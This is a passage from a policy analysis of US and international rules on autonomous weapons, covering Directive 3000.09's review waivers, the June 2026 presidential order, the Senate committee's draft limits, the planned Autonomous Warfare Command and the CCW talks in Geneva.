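In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review. The weapon must still allow people to exercise appropriate judgment, but the three officials who would have checked this no longer do so. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole. The U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2026 has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among the act's notable AI provisions. Under that deadline, much of a short war could be fought before Congress learns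 of a waiver.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria for review, or the Pentagon had waived the requirement. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

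### Arguments over the definitions

The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The directive allows this because it classifies weapons by how the Pentagon intends to use them. If nobody intends to use the autonomous mode, the weapon can skip the senior review. A commander who later wants to use that mode needs specific approval, but the weapon may need no further engineering.

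CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change: treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose a central AI finds a launcher, picks a drone and sends an officer a request, which the officer approves after five seconds. Under the 2023 definitions, the officer selected the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the whole chain counted as the weapon, reviewers could ask whether five seconds was enough. That would prevent the most likely form of accidental delegation, but it would also subject a lot of ordinary staff software to a review process designed for missiles.

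### The orders of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The rules described above date from 2023, and an update may have changed them.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about adopting AI quickly. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling or materially changing an AI system the forces rely on. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon worried that a company could make such changes without approval.

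The order is vague about who decides. AI must "respect the chain of command", which the order defines as a succession of individuals, so an AI can't hold a place in it. But those individuals could comply by setting limits and letting a machine choose targets within them. The order also calls for AI to be controllable, defined as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which describes a person on the loop.

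Senator Ruben Gallego objected to rewriting the policy in a hurry and pressed Hegseth on the risks to US troops (DefenseScoop, 2026). In his letter, he asked how the department would stop enemies from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians, and whether they might exploit such incidents to turn allies against hosting US bases.

Later that month Bloomberg reported on a revision of US targeting doctrine. According to a summary of the report by Life, a state-funded Russian news site with its own reasons to publicise the story, the doctrine allows a move from systems in which an operator always makes the decision to ones in which AI initiates actions under human supervision. The drafters reasoned that faster combat and rivals' progress in AI might force the United States to start using fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the technology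 now in use doesn't select and attack targets by itself. The official presumably meant the newer AI tools, because the Phalanx naval gun has done so for decades.

Staffs use doctrine of this kind to decide what to prepare for, though it doesn't order anyone to delegate. It is in tension with Admiral Cooper's promise, three months earlier, that humans would "always" make the final decision on what to shoot. If the summary is accurate, planners now think they may have to give up that arrangement.

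### What the Senate committee wrote

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would put some limits into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive, and would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

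The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgment requires. People must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon must keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft also prohibits autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it doesn't ban AI from nuclear targeting.

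A power to stop an attack is still weaker than a duty to approve it, and it is hard to apply to a drone that has lost its link. A strict reading of the draft would forbid such a drone to go on choosing targets, since nobody could stop it. A looser reading would require only that someone could stop the drone while the link worked. Commanders facing jamming would have strong reason to prefer the looser reading.

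The text came mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so there was some agreement across parties on keeping people responsible. But the draft isn't law until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, and provisions often change or disappear before then. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Pentagon therefore probably doesn't expect strict testing to decide which weapons it can use.

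### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands normally fight with forces that the Army, Navy and other services have equipped and trained. This one would have "service-like authorities" of its own (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

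The target date for the command is 1 October 2027. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the team doing the groundwork. In a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), they set a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead the command. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Congress may well agree, since the Senate committee had already recommended a robotics command in June. If Congress doesn't act, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

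The command's stated mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare, "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. Neither the mission statement nor the account of Hegseth's speech specifies who would make lethal decisions. The mission could be met with pilots steering every drone or with a swarm that chooses its own targets.

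Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. But Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to keep changing their equipment as they learn, as Ukrainians do. If a unit rewrites its drones' targeting software every two weeks, three senior officials can't study each version. They would have to approve the software in very general terms, waive the review, or slow the unit down, which the command exists to avoid.

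The command would also give some officers a career interest in autonomy, because Hegseth plans new career paths in robotics. ARI warns that programmes build up groups of supporters, and that armies adapt their doctrine to the equipment they already have. Together with Agent Network and the orchestrator project, the command is good evidence that the Pentagon wants far more machines per person. That would make it harder for people to approve every attack, but the Pentagon can buy drones in bulk without having decided to let them choose whom to kill.

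### The decision in Geneva

International rules are at an earlier stage. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, covers arms such as incendiary weapons. On 21 November 2026, its members told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

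Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had suggested a stronger version, in which states would negotiate a treaty and have a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a year sooner. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block what most members want.

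The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions have merit, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the two countries that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block it again in 2028.

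National policies are loose as well. The Cove gives Britain's official wording. For China and Ukraine, the table lists the public positions that Lim and Small Wars Journal report. These positions carry less weight than a formal directive.

| Country | Stated position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight", in a military publication of November 2024 | Whether a person must approve each attack |
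| China | Human commanders keep the final say or the responsibility, according to the armed forces' newspaper | Whether they decide on each target or only on the plan |
| Ukraine | It fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement | How much involvement is enough, and what it may test in occupied territory |

Each government promises people a role, but none of these statements defines that role as approving every attack. Britain's wider guidance refers to "meaningful human control", a phrase that 42 states endorsed in a joint statement in September 2025, but adds that the right involvement depends on context, so an air-defence crew and an infantry commander could both claim to comply while doing very different things.

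### Whether the rules will hold

This record can be read as reassuring. The Pentagon has allowed autonomous weapons under a formal process since 2012 but has apparently used them very little outside air defence. It tested a search-and-attack munition but did not field it. Signing a review encourages caution, because the official is on record as approving a weapon that may one day kill the wrong people. Senators of both parties have now backed human responsibility in writing.

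The directive permitted delegation throughout those years, so it can't be the main reason for the restraint. Poor sensors, cautious officers and strict rules of engagement explain more of it. All three can change while the directive stays the same. Sensors are improving, a new commander can be less cautious, and a headquarters can quickly rewrite its rules of engagement.

The texts therefore better support the more sceptical reading, that the rules are loose enough to allow delegation without formal change. A commander could turn on an approved weapon's autonomous mode, or an AI could send an officer so many requests that approval meant little. The directive would still slow improvisation. US soldiers can't lawfully reprogram an ordinary drone to hunt for targets, as a Ukrainian workshop might, unless senior officials approve it or the deputy secretary waives the review. That could take years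 in peacetime, though a waiver might take a day during combat.

### A minimum set by law

Supporters of a legal minimum want a rule that a defence secretary can't rewrite in 90 days. ARI's proposed five-second window for a human decision would make human approval the default and autonomy an exception that somebody has to justify. ARI also wants Congress to act before the forces depend on the new systems, because adding limits later will be harder. A law could also help cautious officers under pressure to skip approvals, who could cite it instead of defending a personal preference.

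Opponents reply that such a law would restrain only those who obey it. In his order, Trump accuses rivals of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Kendall thinks a state could hide an automatic trigger from any inspector. A treaty has the same weakness. Governments frustrated with the talks in Geneva could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

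This is a strong objection to relying on a treaty for protection from an enemy's weapons, but a weaker one to a domestic law, which can prevent mistaken attacks by a country's own forces whatever its rivals do. A five-second wait need not prevent an attack on a moving target. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves about 83 metres in that time, which a guided weapon can easily allow for. ARI would also exempt urgent defence. But where the link has failed, nobody can use the five seconds, so the force must give up the attack or obtain a waiver.

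ARI would let operational commanders grant those waivers, whereas the directive reserves its waiver for the deputy secretary of defence. On a front with constant jamming, commanders would probably waive the minimum every day, so it would restrict them least where autonomous weapons were most useful. A window for autonomous attacks also wouldn't stop an officer from approving an AI's list at 20 seconds a name. The Senate committee's record-keeping requirement could help more in that case, if Congress enacted it and extended it to targeting software, because inspectors could then check how carefully officers had reviewed each target.
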